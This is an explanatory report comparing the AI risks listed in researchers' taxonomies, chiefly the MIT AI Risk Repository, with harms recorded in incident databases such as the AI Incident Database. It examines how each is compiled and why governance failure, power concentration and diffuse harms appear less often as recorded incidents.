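# Governance and Society-Wide Risks in AI Research Compared with the AI Harms Recorded as Incidents

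## The question and its basic terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers publish lists of harms that AI might cause, while other groups collect reports of harms it has apparently already caused. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares one source of each kind and finds that governance, effects on society and loss of human agency, which researchers stress, account for only a small part of the recorded incidents.

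Most recorded incidents instead involve fraud, deepfakes (fabricated video or audio of real people), biased decisions or malfunctions. The reason for this mismatch matters to anyone in a ministry or company who has to divide a limited budget between AI problems. If researchers are correctly anticipating harms that haven't yet made the news, the incident record is a poor guide to what needs attention. If they are speculating, money and talent are going to harms that may never happen while people lose their savings to voice-cloning scams.

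*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) describes the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database of risks that the researchers extracted from published taxonomies (schemes that sort AI risks into named categories). They grouped these risks into 7 domains and 24 subdomains. The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public collection of AI incidents, taken mostly from news reports and reviewed by its editors.

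### Risk, hazard, incident and harm

Much of the vocabulary comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Perset and Aranda (2024) wrote the OECD's definitions in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* after a review of more than 30 standards, laws and other frameworks. Rao and colleagues follow these definitions in separating risk from harm.

For Perset and Aranda, risk depends on the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. An explosion at a chemical plant is a greater risk in a crowded district than in an empty one, even if it is equally likely in both. They leave open how to combine probability and severity. The simplest way is to multiply them. A one-in-a-hundred chance of losing $10,000 is then the same risk as a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million, because the expected loss in both cases is $100.

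An AI hazard is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to harm. If it does lead to harm, directly or indirectly, it is an AI incident. The harm may be to people's health, the running of critical infrastructure, human rights and other legally protected rights, or property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda use "actual harm" for a risk that has materialised as harm, and "materialised harm" means the same thing.

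A program that can copy anyone's voice from a short recording could let a stranger phone a woman, sound exactly like her son and beg for money. As long as nobody has done this, the program is a hazard. The risk is a judgement about how many such calls will come and how much their victims will lose. In the AIID, a report about the program at this stage would count as an "issue", the editors' word for a harm that has yet to occur or be detected.

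Now suppose a stranger calls the woman using the cloned voice, and she goes to her bank, where a clerk who suspects a scam stops the transfer. Perset and Aranda would still call this a hazard, because they count near misses as hazards. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives almost exactly this case as an example of near harm, which the AIID accepts as an incident if something outside the system prevented the harm. If the cloning service's own filter had refused to copy the voice, the editors would usually not count the episode at all.

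If the clerk notices nothing and the payment goes through, harm has occurred and the event is an incident in both vocabularies. In the OECD's version, it is harm to property, which includes financial loss.

The woman may also be ashamed and tell nobody. She has lost the same sum, and an incident has taken place under the OECD's definition, but no journalist writes about it. Materialised harm can therefore go unrecorded in any database, and the amount missing is unknown. Atherton and McGregor describe the AIID as a record of publicly documented allegations, and its editors do not rule on whether every allegation is true. Rao and colleagues call the database's contents "real-world harms", which is convenient shorthand but slightly too strong, because some entries are near misses or unproven claims.

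According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), no consensus definition of an AI incident had emerged by July 2025. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) still found that most policy definitions, including those of the OECD and the EU's AI Act, require harm to have occurred, while broader definitions include potential harm. This report uses the broader sense because Rao and colleagues took their incidents from the AIID. An incident here is a reported event in which an AI system is said to have caused, or nearly caused, harm.

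The meaning of "risk" also shifts. Slattery and colleagues define an AI risk as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence connected with developing or deploying AI, a wording they take from the Society for Risk Analysis. They did not record how likely or severe each risk is. An entry in their repository shows that somebody thought a danger worth naming, but the number of entries on a subject does not measure how dangerous it is.

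### What makes a risk society-wide

A society-wide risk is a possible harm to institutions, an economy or a whole population, beyond any identifiable victims. Size alone does not make a harm society-wide. If a fraud empties a hundred thousand bank accounts, the police could in principle list every victim. The harm is society-wide if people stop believing any voice on the telephone and hospitals can no longer reach their patients, because that loss also falls on people whom no fraudster called.

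The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm using the example of a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. Each person the system wrongs suffers individual harm, and the wrongs to all of them together make up collective harm. Societal harm is damage to the interest that everyone, including people the system never scans, has in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. The distinction matters in practice even if, as a metaphysical matter, society's interests are arguably just the interests of many people. A court could compensate every person the system had wronged, and other citizens would still be living in a society that treats people unequally.

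Smuha's category is narrower than the one AI risk researchers commonly use. Slattery and colleagues put job losses and worse working conditions in their socioeconomic domain, although each lost job has an identifiable victim. Job losses in large enough numbers also reduce tax receipts and the bargaining power of people still employed, so they can count as society-wide in either category.

Governance failure means rules and oversight that are too weak or too slow to manage AI risks. For example, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that by May 2026 only the EU, California and New York had adopted requirements to report AI incidents, with New York's starting in 2027. The two American laws apply to only a handful of developers. Everywhere else, no AI-specific law requires a company to tell the authorities when its AI system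 injures a customer. Governance failure fits awkwardly on a list of harms because a missing rule hurts nobody by itself, but allows some other harm to happen or continue. An editor who records that harm will probably describe the injury or the fraud and have no reason to mention the missing rule.

Power concentration, which the MIT taxonomy calls "power centralization", occurs when AI places wealth or control with a few people or organizations. Suppose three firms came to own every AI system good enough to run a country's hospitals, courts and tax offices. The firms could then dictate terms to the government, even if every contract along the way had been lawful and every customer satisfied. Nobody could identify a particular day on which the harm occurred.

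Diffuse harm is harm spread so thinly over many people or years that no single event or victim shows it. If an insurer's pricing model wrongly adds $4 a month to the bills of a million customers, each loses $48 a year, but together they lose $48 million. According to Smuha, such people seldom complain because they often cannot tell that an opaque system has harmed them, and when they can, a challenge would cost more than it could recover. Harm that builds up over years may also lack a specific event to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, says that growing dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a distinct reportable event, so incident counts probably understate them. According to Sidhu and colleagues, how to count harm from one model across many people is still an open problem.

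Diffuse harm and society-wide harm often occur together, but either can occur without the other. The insurer has a list of the customers it overcharged, so they can be identified even if none of them ever finds out. An AI-assisted cyberattack that shut down a national power grid would harm a whole society within the hour, and newspapers across the country would report it.

### Society-wide, long-run and existential

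"Society-wide", "long-run" and "existential" mean different things, though people who argue about AI often use them interchangeably. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. "Long-run" describes when a harm would occur, and "society-wide" describes who or what would suffer it. Perset and Aranda list the scope of a harm, its timeframe, its severity and its reversibility as separate dimensions, so a harm can rank high on one and low on another. Job losses, for example, can be society-wide and happening now, while a teenager's dependence on a chatbot companion may take ten years to show its full effect and still harm only that teenager. Extinction would be society-wide, but most society-wide risks do not threaten humanity's survival.

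*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020) identifies the same confusion in how researchers describe their priorities. It argues that "near-term" and "long-term" combine four separate distinctions: how advanced the AI systems under study are, how far ahead their impacts lie, how certain those impacts are and how extreme they are. All four are matters of degree. Research on how today's hiring software will affect wages over thirty years, for example, is near-term in the technology it studies and long-term in the impacts it considers.

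The distinction matters because of how the MIT taxonomy groups risks. Its socioeconomic and environmental domain covers power centralization, inequality and declining job quality, the devaluation of human effort, competitive races between developers, governance failure and environmental harm. AI systems that pursue goals of their own, the usual subject of extinction scenarios, are in a different domain, along with ordinary technical unreliability. Weapons and mass harm come under malicious use. So the subjects that Rao and colleagues found to be more prominent in research than in the incident record are mostly not the ones people mean when they call AI risk science fiction. Critics therefore can't dismiss concerns about the electricity consumption of data centres by showing that extinction through AI is wildly improbable, and defenders can't support a forecast about wages by pointing to the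 gravity of extinction.

### Whether the gap exists, what produces it and whether it is justified

Disputes about the mismatch tend to run three questions together, and evidence on one of them easily passes for evidence on another.

To find out whether the gap exists, someone has to sort both records under the same headings and compare each subject's share. The comparison needs care, because a subject's share can fall when nothing about the subject has changed. If an incident record has 100 entries, 10 of them about loss of human agency, and editors then add 100 cases of fraud, the share about loss of human agency drops from 10% to 5%, even though people are no safer from it.

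Any gap between the harms that researchers emphasise and those recorded as incidents may have more than one cause. The harms that researchers emphasise may be rare or still to come, or they may be common but badly recorded. Mengesha and colleagues point out that any raw count of incidents mixes up how readily people notice and report harm, how widely AI systems are used, and how often their use does damage. They add that databases drawn from the news overrepresent sudden, dramatic events relative to chronic, diffuse ones. The researchers' lists are also biased, since anyone writing a taxonomy has good reason to include a conceivable danger whether it happens daily or has never happened.

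It is harder to say whether researchers emphasise the right risks, and neither record can settle it. The answer depends on how probable and severe the harms are, how early anyone would have to act to prevent them, and how much other problems are neglected as a result. Rao and colleagues defend the emphasis as forward-looking, arguing that systemic harms take longer to materialise and reach the news less often. That is a good explanation of why the AIID would contain few such harms even if they were common, but it is not evidence that they are common or on their way, because the database would look much the same if they were neither.

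Sceptics make the opposite mistake when they conclude from the small number of recorded incidents that researchers are speculating. That follows only if real harms of this kind would have been recorded as incidents, which is doubtful, particularly for diffuse harm. Both sides need evidence from outside the two records, such as statistics on wages and market power, or what became of warnings that researchers gave years ago.

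## How researchers' risk lists are compiled and what they contain

The MIT AI Risk Repository combines risk lists that other people wrote, the oldest from 2016. Its contents therefore depend on what those people worried about and on how the MIT team found the lists, copied the entries and sorted them.

### Finding the lists

In April 2024, Slattery and colleagues searched Scopus, an index of academic publications, and seven websites where researchers post papers before peer review. They looked for documents that combined a term for AI with "risk", "harm" or "hazard" and with "framework", "review" or some form of "taxonomy". A document qualified if its main purpose was to propose, not just cite, a structured classification of AI risks that applied across countries and industries.

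They also excluded documents about a single category of risk, a rule they added after registering their plan for the study. Economists could therefore write hundreds of papers on AI and wages, and competition lawyers could write hundreds on market power, without adding an entry to the repository. The repository shows which risks authors mention when they try to cover the whole subject, not how much research is done on each one.

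Two researchers screened the search results, after agreeing on 21 of 23 records in a trial batch. They used software that learns from its users' decisions and moves the most promising records to the front of the queue, so that they could stop reading once relevant documents ran out. To test this process, they checked whether it would find four papers they knew belonged in the review. Three appeared, but a bug had left the fourth several thousand records back. When the researchers switched to a different model, it appeared within the first two records. This check could not have shown whether the process missed relevant papers they didn't already know about.

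Next the team followed citations forwards and backwards from the documents they had, and asked the authors and other experts what was missing. This brought the total to 43 documents, about half of them from the original search. Later additions have come from recommendations by experts, authors and users of a public form. The team accepted 22 of 44 recommended documents between May 2024 and March 2025, and 9 of 78 between then and December 2025. The lower rate may mean that few broad lists remained to be found, at least by people who knew about the project.

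### Sorting the entries

Five researchers copied each risk category and subcategory, with its description, into a spreadsheet. They kept the original wording, so the same risk can appear many times in different words.

The team sorted the entries using a method called "best-fit framework synthesis". Researchers choose the existing scheme that best suits their material, sort what they can with it, and revise it until everything else fits. This is quicker than inventing categories from scratch, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the starting scheme shapes how researchers see the rest of the material.

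They started from a 2022 taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It covered only language models and divided 20 risks among six areas: discrimination and hate speech, information hazards such as privacy leaks, misinformation, malicious uses, human-computer interaction, and environmental and socioeconomic harms.

One of the MIT researchers tried this scheme on 100 entries. The entries that didn't fit were most often about the failures and security weaknesses of AI systems themselves, so the team added a seventh domain for technical problems and a subdomain for security. They also added subdomains for races between developers, governance failure, and the delegation of essential decisions to AI (which later became "loss of human agency and autonomy"). After another 100 entries, they broadened the wording to cover AI systems other than language models.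 The same researcher then sorted the remaining 577, and the team separated AI systems with dangerous capabilities from AI systems that pursue their own goals. The team later added the 24th subdomain, on harm from AI systems interacting with one another.

A single researcher normally chose the category for each entry. Each entry had to go in only one category, even if it fit several. AI-generated disinformation, for example, fits under both misinformation and malicious use.

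These choices can change what a category covers, as happened with "power centralization". DeepMind's taxonomy had a category for people who lack the hardware, software or skills to benefit from AI. The MIT team first replaced this with "unfair distribution of benefits" and then, in the next revision, with "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". The subdomain now includes both entries about people who can't afford a good AI system and entries about governments that use AI to entrench themselves. The team also counts DeepMind's taxonomy among the documents that cover this subdomain, although none of its 20 headings mentions concentrated power. The team's figures for power centralization therefore overstate, by an unknown amount, how often researchers list the concentration of power as a risk.

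### Where the society-wide categories came from

DeepMind's taxonomy had no separate headings for races between developers, governance failure or loss of human agency. The MIT team added them because they appeared in other lists, some from outside AI research. Slattery and colleagues found job losses, loss of human agency and governance failure in a literature review that Meek and colleagues at Portland State University presented at a technology management conference in 2016. A 2018 report by the insurer Allianz covered power centralization, inequality, governance failure and environmental harm, and raised the possibility of a totalitarian regime. Wirtz and two colleagues, writing on public administration in 2020, covered weak governance, inequality and loss of human agency.

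Many of these dangers are what Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe called "structural" risks, which arise when AI changes the circumstances and incentives under which everyone acts. In a 2019 essay, they argued that people who divided AI dangers into accidents and misuse were overlooking these risks. The essay isn't among the repository's documents, and the MIT taxonomy has no domain called "structural", but its subdomain on competitive dynamics covers much the same risks.

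Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published a first version of their taxonomy in 2021. By November 2025 it had 1,106 citations, more than any other document in the repository. The taxonomy covered inequality, job quality and environmental harm alongside hate speech and privacy leaks. In the 2022 version, the environmental and socioeconomic area contained four risks: environmental harm, inequality and worse jobs, damage to creative economies, and unequal access to benefits. Weidinger and colleagues labelled the last three "anticipated" rather than "observed".

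In their 2023 taxonomy of societal-scale risks, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell sorted harms large enough to affect a whole society by accountability, asking whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together and whether they meant to cause it. The taxonomy can therefore include harm that results from many people's actions and that no one person intended. Slattery and colleagues sorted the paper's risks into four subdomains: competitive dynamics, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. Only the first two belong to the socioeconomic and environmental domain, so even a paper devoted to society-wide risk counts partly towards other domains. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, covered power centralization, competition and governance failure, along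 with weapons and AI systems that pursue their own goals.

An insurer and scholars of public administration were listing several of these categories years before ChatGPT, so one group of people worried about extinction can't have invented them all. But the repetition of a risk across documents is weaker evidence for it than it looks, because an author can copy a risk from an earlier list without finding new grounds for believing in it. Slattery and colleagues classed 27 of the documents as narrative or systematic reviews of earlier literature, and 32 did not explain their methods in any detail.

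### What the lists contain

The first version of the repository, in 2024, held 777 risks from 43 documents. MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, said at the time that even the most thorough existing framework missed about 30% of the risks in the full collection. By March 2025 the repository held 1,612 risks from 65 documents. The fourth version, released in December 2025, added nine documents and, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025), about 200 new risk categories. The published totals show a smaller increase of 113, to 1,725 risks from 74 documents in the 2026 edition of the paper. As of August 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's guide to its website listed no later version.

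The table gives each domain's share of all risks in the repository and the share of documents that mention at least one risk in that domain. Both sets of figures come from Slattery and colleagues.

| Domain | Share of risks, March 2025 | Share of documents, March 2025 | Share of risks, 2026 edition | Share of documents, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 15% | 70% | 14% | 70% |
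| Privacy and security | 12% | 68% | 13% | 67% |
| Misinformation | 4% | 46% | 5% | 47% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 71% | 16% | 73% |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | 49% | 7% | 52% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 19% | 76% | 19% | 77% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 75% | 26% | 78% |

System safety is the largest domain by number of risks in both editions. The socioeconomic and environmental domain is second, but about as many documents cover it, give or take one. Much of the system safety domain concerns ordinary failures. Its largest subdomain, with 8% of all risks in the 2026 edition, covers AI systems that do their job badly or break down in unfamiliar conditions. Another 7% of risks involve AI systems that pursue their own goals.

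In the March 2025 version, the socioeconomic and environmental domain included power centralization (4% of risks and 41% of documents), governance failure (4% and 30%) and competitive dynamics (1% and 21%). In the 2026 edition, governance failure fell to 27% of documents and the other figures were unchanged. Inequality and declining job quality was the most widely covered society-wide subdomain, at 44% of documents, but more documents covered unfair discrimination (63%) and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (60%).

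Besides slow legislation, the governance entries describe regulators who know less about AI systems than the companies that make them, and courts that can't work out who is liable when a system causes harm. The entries on competitive dynamics describe companies that skimp on safety to stay ahead of rivals, and governments that do the same in an arms race. Authors often have trouble saying who or what is to blame for a society-wide harm. Half of the entries on loss of human agency present neither a person nor an AI system as the clear cause.

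The share of the repository that concerns society-wide risk depends on which categories are counted. The socioeconomic and environmental domain and loss of human agency together make up about 22% of the 2026 edition. Adding the subdomains for disinformation and surveillance at scale and for the loss of a shared sense of reality, which Slattery and colleagues put in other domains, raises the share to about 29%. By either count, most of the risks researchers list are not society-wide. Researchers can be said to stress society-wide risks only in comparison with the incident record, where Rao and colleagues found them even less common.

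### Why entry counts are a weak measure of emphasis

Even these percentages don't reliably show which risks researchers think are important, because taxonomies include both likely and remote dangers. Only 12 of the 74 documents define risk, and most of those 12 define it as some combination of probability and severity. One outside expert who reviewed the MIT team's scheme for classifying causes suggested recording the probability and severity of each entry, because policymakers would need them. The team agreed that this would be useful but left it for later work.

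The count also depends on how finely authors divide a subject. Suppose that two papers cover the same four risks: power concentration, governance failure, fraud and biased decisions. The first lists each risk as one entry, so society-wide risks make up two of its four entries, or 50%. The second splits fraud into voice cloning, phishing and fake investment sites, and splits biased decisions into hiring, lending and policing, so society-wide risks make up two of its eight entries, or 25%. Anyone comparing the percentages would conclude that the first paper places twice as much emphasis on society-wide risks, even though both cover the same concerns.

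The documents that divide risks most finely have the most influence on a combined database's totals. The repository's first 43 documents supplied about 18 entries each. If the team left those entries unchanged, the next 22 documents supplied about 38 each, so a third of the documents in the March 2025 version accounted for just over half of its risks.

This can change which of two subjects ranks higher. In the 2026 edition, harm from AI systems interacting with one another accounts for 3% of risks but appears in only 7% of documents, or about five of them. One of the five, by Hammond and colleagues (2025), covers only this subject, which seems to conflict with the rule against documents on a single category of risk. Competitive dynamics accounts for only 1% of risks but appears in 21% of documents, three times as many. Slattery and colleagues described competitive dynamics as relatively underexplored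 based on the 1% figure, which seems unfair given that about one document in five includes it.

Counting documents removes the effect of splitting, since both papers in the example would count once for each of their four concerns. It is the better measure for most purposes, but it treats a passing mention and a long chapter alike. It also gives extra weight to organizations that publish often. The repository counts three versions of DeepMind's taxonomy, from 2021, 2022 and 2023, and two editions of the *International AI Safety Report* as five separate documents.

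Broad domains also have an advantage, because a document counts towards a domain if it mentions any of its subdomains. The socioeconomic and environmental domain has six subdomains and misinformation has only two, which must explain some of the difference between 77% and 47%. A paper that mentions the electricity consumption of data centres and no other societal risk still counts towards the 77%, so that figure does not mean that three-quarters of researchers' lists deal with governance or the concentration of power.

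## How incident databases are compiled and what they leave out

An entry in the AIID starts with a document, usually a news story, that somebody submits. The database had collected 6,173 documents by May 2026, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026). Several documents often describe the same event. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the number of incidents at 1,600, or roughly one for every four documents. The editors' decisions between submission and publication determine which harms can appear in the record.

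### From a court filing to a database entry

In 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion containing AI-generated legal errors in a New York bankruptcy case, *In re Prince Global Holdings Limited*. Atherton and McGregor use the motion as a recurring example in their guide for editors of the AI Incident Database.

Anyone can submit a document about such a case through a form on the database's website. The submitter enters the document's web address, title, author, dates and full text, and marks it as an incident or an issue. For the first source on a new incident, editors prefer a public document that establishes what happened, such as a court filing or a regulator's notice, or else a well-sourced independent report.

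An editor then decides whether the event qualifies. The AIID defines an incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system "is implicated". In practice, the editor checks that a specific event happened and that an identifiable AI system helped cause it, even if the exact model is unknown. The event must also have involved harm, or a credible near miss, beyond ordinary inconvenience, and at least one source must support all this.

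The motion qualifies as an incident because the firm filed it on a particular day and its errors burdened the court and the other parties. To judge causation, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the only cause, or even the main one. If a colleague had caught the errors before the firm filed the motion, there would normally be no incident, because errors in a private draft harm nobody.

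Next, the editor checks whether the incident already has an entry. A second newspaper's story, an apology from the firm or a penalty from the judge would all go under the same incident. Another firm's defective motion would be a new incident, though the editor could record it as a "variant" of the first if it involved the same AI system, similar causes and similar harm.

The editor also writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and names who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. For the motion, the user is Sullivan & Cromwell and the harmed parties include the court. The editor names the developer only if a source does. Atherton and McGregor warn editors against guessing the developer from a law firm's list of clients.

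The last step is to classify the incidents. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* includes schemes for types of harm and technical causes, as well as the MIT taxonomy. Classifying incidents by hand is slow. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents, of which people had classified only 214 by harm and 188 by technical cause.

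The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to apply the MIT taxonomy. For each incident, the tool sends two requests to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, according to *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025). For the first, the model summarises the reports, lists the harms and chooses a domain, a subdomain and a type of cause. For the second, it rates the severity of the harms in ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and harm to democratic norms. None of the ten is specifically about lost jobs or concentrated power.

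Mylius estimated from spot-checks that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. That figure doesn't measure how often the model chooses the wrong domain, an error that matters more when comparing the incidents with researchers' lists. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that nobody has completed a systematic validation study and that users should treat the patterns as indicative.

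### Two other collections

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects its entries with software instead of relying on submissions. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The monitor also covers hazards, so it can include stories about harm that AI could plausibly cause.

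The AIAAIC Repository (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) works more like the AIID, with people reviewing submissions from the public. Its definition, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, describes an incident as a "sudden" event that comes to public attention as some kind of disruption or crisis, whether it has caused harm or only might. Because the definition specifies sudden events, the repository is a poor source for studying harm that builds up over decades.

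### What the record contains

The most detailed published breakdown of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, covers an older version than the one with 1,600 incidents. It attributes 426 incidents, or 35% of the total, to malicious actors, which implies that this version covered about 1,200. Fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, a single subdomain, accounted for 329 of the 426, or about 27% of all incidents. AI system failures and limitations was the second-largest domain, at 22%. The model classified the harm as intentional in 51% of all incidents.

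Malicious actors accounted for 57% of the incidents reported in 2025. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Timeline*, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents, after a steep rise since 2022. The share of intentional incidents has risen every year since 2021, while the share that the model attributes to a lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year. Because deepfakes increased so quickly, the number of these failures may have risen even as their share fell.

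In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) combined the AIID with the AIAAIC Repository and kept the 499 incidents in which the fault lay with generative AI, which produces new text, images, audio or video. Two of the researchers classified every incident by hand and discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus. Malicious use was the most common cause, contributing to 198 incidents (40%). Developers' collection and use of data contributed to 86, false statements by AI systems to 56, and the resources needed to train and run the systems to three.

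Most of these incidents harmed people who had not used the AI system, such as the subjects of deepfakes. Li and colleagues contrast this with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, in which most of the harm was not malicious and fell on people using the systems. They attribute the difference to generative AI, which is plausible, but the earlier researchers used a language model to classify their incidents, so some of the difference may come from the method of classification.

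Li and colleagues also found incidents that harmed society as a whole, including deepfakes that spread false stories about politicians or current events. But when a report didn't establish whether anyone was harmed, they assumed the worst case. Their results are therefore a better guide to the kinds of harm the reported incidents could have caused than to how much harm occurred.

### Harm without a date

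Incident databases can more easily record a harm to society when it is tied to a specific event, such as the publication of a deepfake of a politician, than when it develops gradually. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022), written by three people working on the AI Incident Database (AIID), calls the database's definition of an incident "eventy" and describes a backlog of submissions that didn't meet it.

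Under the current guide, editors record many such submissions as issues. Atherton and McGregor tell them to do this when a study reports a pattern of harm without identifying particular cases, and when a statistical disparity has no identifiable events behind it. Suppose economists found that machine translation had lowered translators' pay by 10% over five years. Their study would normally be an issue, however good the evidence. One translator's dismissal after a faulty AI performance review, however, could be an incident.

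Li and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own data. They say, for example, that the loss of human creativity and critical thinking is unlikely to appear in their data because it can be measured only over months or years. When an AI company used copyrighted pictures, they recorded the copyright violation but chose not to speculate about whether it might eventually make artists' work less valuable.

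The AIID does include some long-running harms. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. Paeth and colleagues say it is unclear when the algorithm entered the process, when the harm ended, or whether each family's case should be a separate incident. The database has a single entry for the whole scandal, so a simple count treats it the same as one defective court motion.

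Paeth and colleagues also say that the AIID chooses to include harms to society even when no individual has clearly suffered. Their example is a report that YouTube's recommendations disproportionately showed claims of election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to tell whether that report would qualify under the 2026 guide, because it describes a difference between groups of viewers rather than a particular event. But the guide lists "epistemic integrity" and "environmental quality" among the interests that an incident can harm, so editors can record damage to them if they can tie it to a bounded episode.

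### Harm without an identifiable cause

An editor must also be able to connect the harm to an AI system, not just to an AI company. This rule excludes much of what researchers mean by power concentration. If an AI company buys its three largest rivals and raises its prices, millions of customers may lose money without any AI system causing the loss. The rule is reasonable, because the AIID would otherwise fill up with business news, but it means the database can't show whether AI companies are becoming too powerful.

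Other society-wide harms do come from AI systems but cannot be traced to a particular case. Recruitment software can cause harms of this kind, although some of its harms are traceable. The AIID's Incident 37, for example, concerns an Amazon recruiting tool that ranked female applicants lower. The case involved one employer and one tool, and an editor could identify the group it put at a disadvantage.

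Now suppose that employers across a whole economy use screening software, and that 100,000 people apply for jobs. Without the software, each would have had a 20% chance of being hired. The software lowers that to 19%. Instead of 20,000 of them finding work, 19,000 do, so the software has cost these applicants 1,000 jobs. (Other people may get those jobs instead, so total employment need not fall.)

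Employers rejected 81,000 applicants, 80,000 of whom they would have rejected without the software. The chance that any given rejected applicant lost a job because of the software is therefore 1,000 divided by 81,000, or about 1.2%. If an editor asked whether a particular applicant would probably have been rejected anyway, the answer would be yes for all 81,000, even though the software caused 1,000 of the rejections.

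The effect would also be undetectable at any one company. If an employer compared 500 screened applicants with 500 similar people it had not screened, chance could easily make the hiring rates differ by four or five percentage points, so a one-point difference would not be evidence of an effect. With 100,000 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 0.4 points, so a researcher with the right data could find the effect. But the result would be a statistical disparity that could not be traced to identifiable events, which the AIID's guide treats as an "issue" rather than an incident.

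If the employers had all bought the same product and a lawsuit exposed it, an editor could probably record its use as one continuing incident, but if they had bought products from a dozen companies, there would be no obvious single incident to record.

### Conditions that make harm likelier

Governance failure and competitive dynamics rarely appear as incidents because they are conditions that make harm more likely, whereas an incident is a harm or a near miss.

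Suppose a company skips a safety test so it can release a medical chatbot before its rival does. No law requires the test. The chatbot then tells a patient to take twice the safe dose, and she ends up in hospital. A risk taxonomy could list the race between the companies, the missing law and the bad advice as three risks, but in an incident database the patient's injury is one incident. If editors also created entries for the race and the missing law, they would count her injury three times.

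They could mention the race when describing the injury, but they would seldom have the evidence. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave out speculation about motives. Sidhu and colleagues explain that to find out whether a company's governance contributed to an incident, investigators need its internal records, such as those showing its design decisions, its safeguards and who approved them. Journalists rarely have these records.

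The number of incidents classified as governance failures is therefore almost useless as evidence about governance. A low number doesn't show that the rules are adequate or that many governance harms go unreported. Even if every AI harm were reported to the AI Incident Database, the number could stay low, because the database would record the harms as injuries, frauds and unfair decisions. To learn how often weak rules contributed, researchers would have to investigate the causes of each incident. Sidhu and colleagues list the mismatch between forward-looking risk categories and records of actual incidents as an open problem.

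This reasoning doesn't apply to the whole socioeconomic and environmental domain. Inequality, worse jobs and pollution are harms, so their absence from a database needs another explanation. Power concentration is harder to classify. It is a condition because it makes abuse of power more likely, but people who value having a say in how their society is run would regard losing that say as a harm in itself.

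### What reaches the news

Even a harm with a date and a clear cause goes unrecorded if nobody pays attention to it. Li and colleagues suggest that news outlets may overreport sensational subjects the public understands fairly well, such as deepfake impersonations. They may underreport problems that companies find during development, because companies have little incentive to publish them. News coverage probably also misses many employees and students who use AI without permission, since these users have good reason to hide it.

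Journalists can report a harm more easily when its victim is visible. A finance director tricked by a deepfake into sending money abroad knows what happened and can show a reporter the bank transfer, but a rejected job applicant usually doesn't know that software was involved. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the companies behind an AI system may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects. That leaves detection to the people affected, who, as Smuha observed, often can't tell that a system has harmed them.

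Language probably also affects which incidents get recorded. The AIID's editors write their records in English, and the OECD monitor relies on international news outlets. A local Bengali newspaper's story about a faulty loan-scoring system is less likely to reach either of them than the same story in a large American newspaper.

### How labour appears in two trackers

Labour is a useful test of these explanations because AI can harm workers through both sudden events and gradual changes to a whole economy. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched August 2024 data from the AIID and the OECD monitor for incidents involving workers.

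The AIID had no filter for workers, so Ledford searched its 721 incidents for seven terms, including "hiring", "scheduling" and "unemployment". The searches found about 126 incidents. After reading the news reports, Ledford classed 57 of these as labour-related, which is 8% of the database. Ledford included only reports that AI had already contributed to harms or risks for workers in the workplace. Ledford excluded speculation about future harm, and monopolistic behaviour unless it concerned the job market.

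The results for individual search terms fit the idea that events with a clear date are more likely to be recorded. "Worker death" led to eight labour-related incidents and "unemployment" to only four. Far more people lose their jobs than die at work, but a death has a date, a place and a victim whom a journalist can name. The numbers are too small to prove much, and Ledford's terms did not include "layoffs" or "redundancy", so the search could have missed reports of job losses.

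Ledford also found that journalists' choices affect whether an incident looks like a labour problem. Reports on the Amazon recruiting tool differed over what had gone wrong, and some blamed sexist data. In many other incidents, labour was only in the background of the coverage. An incident could therefore count as labour-related because of one article among several, so someone had to read them all to classify it.

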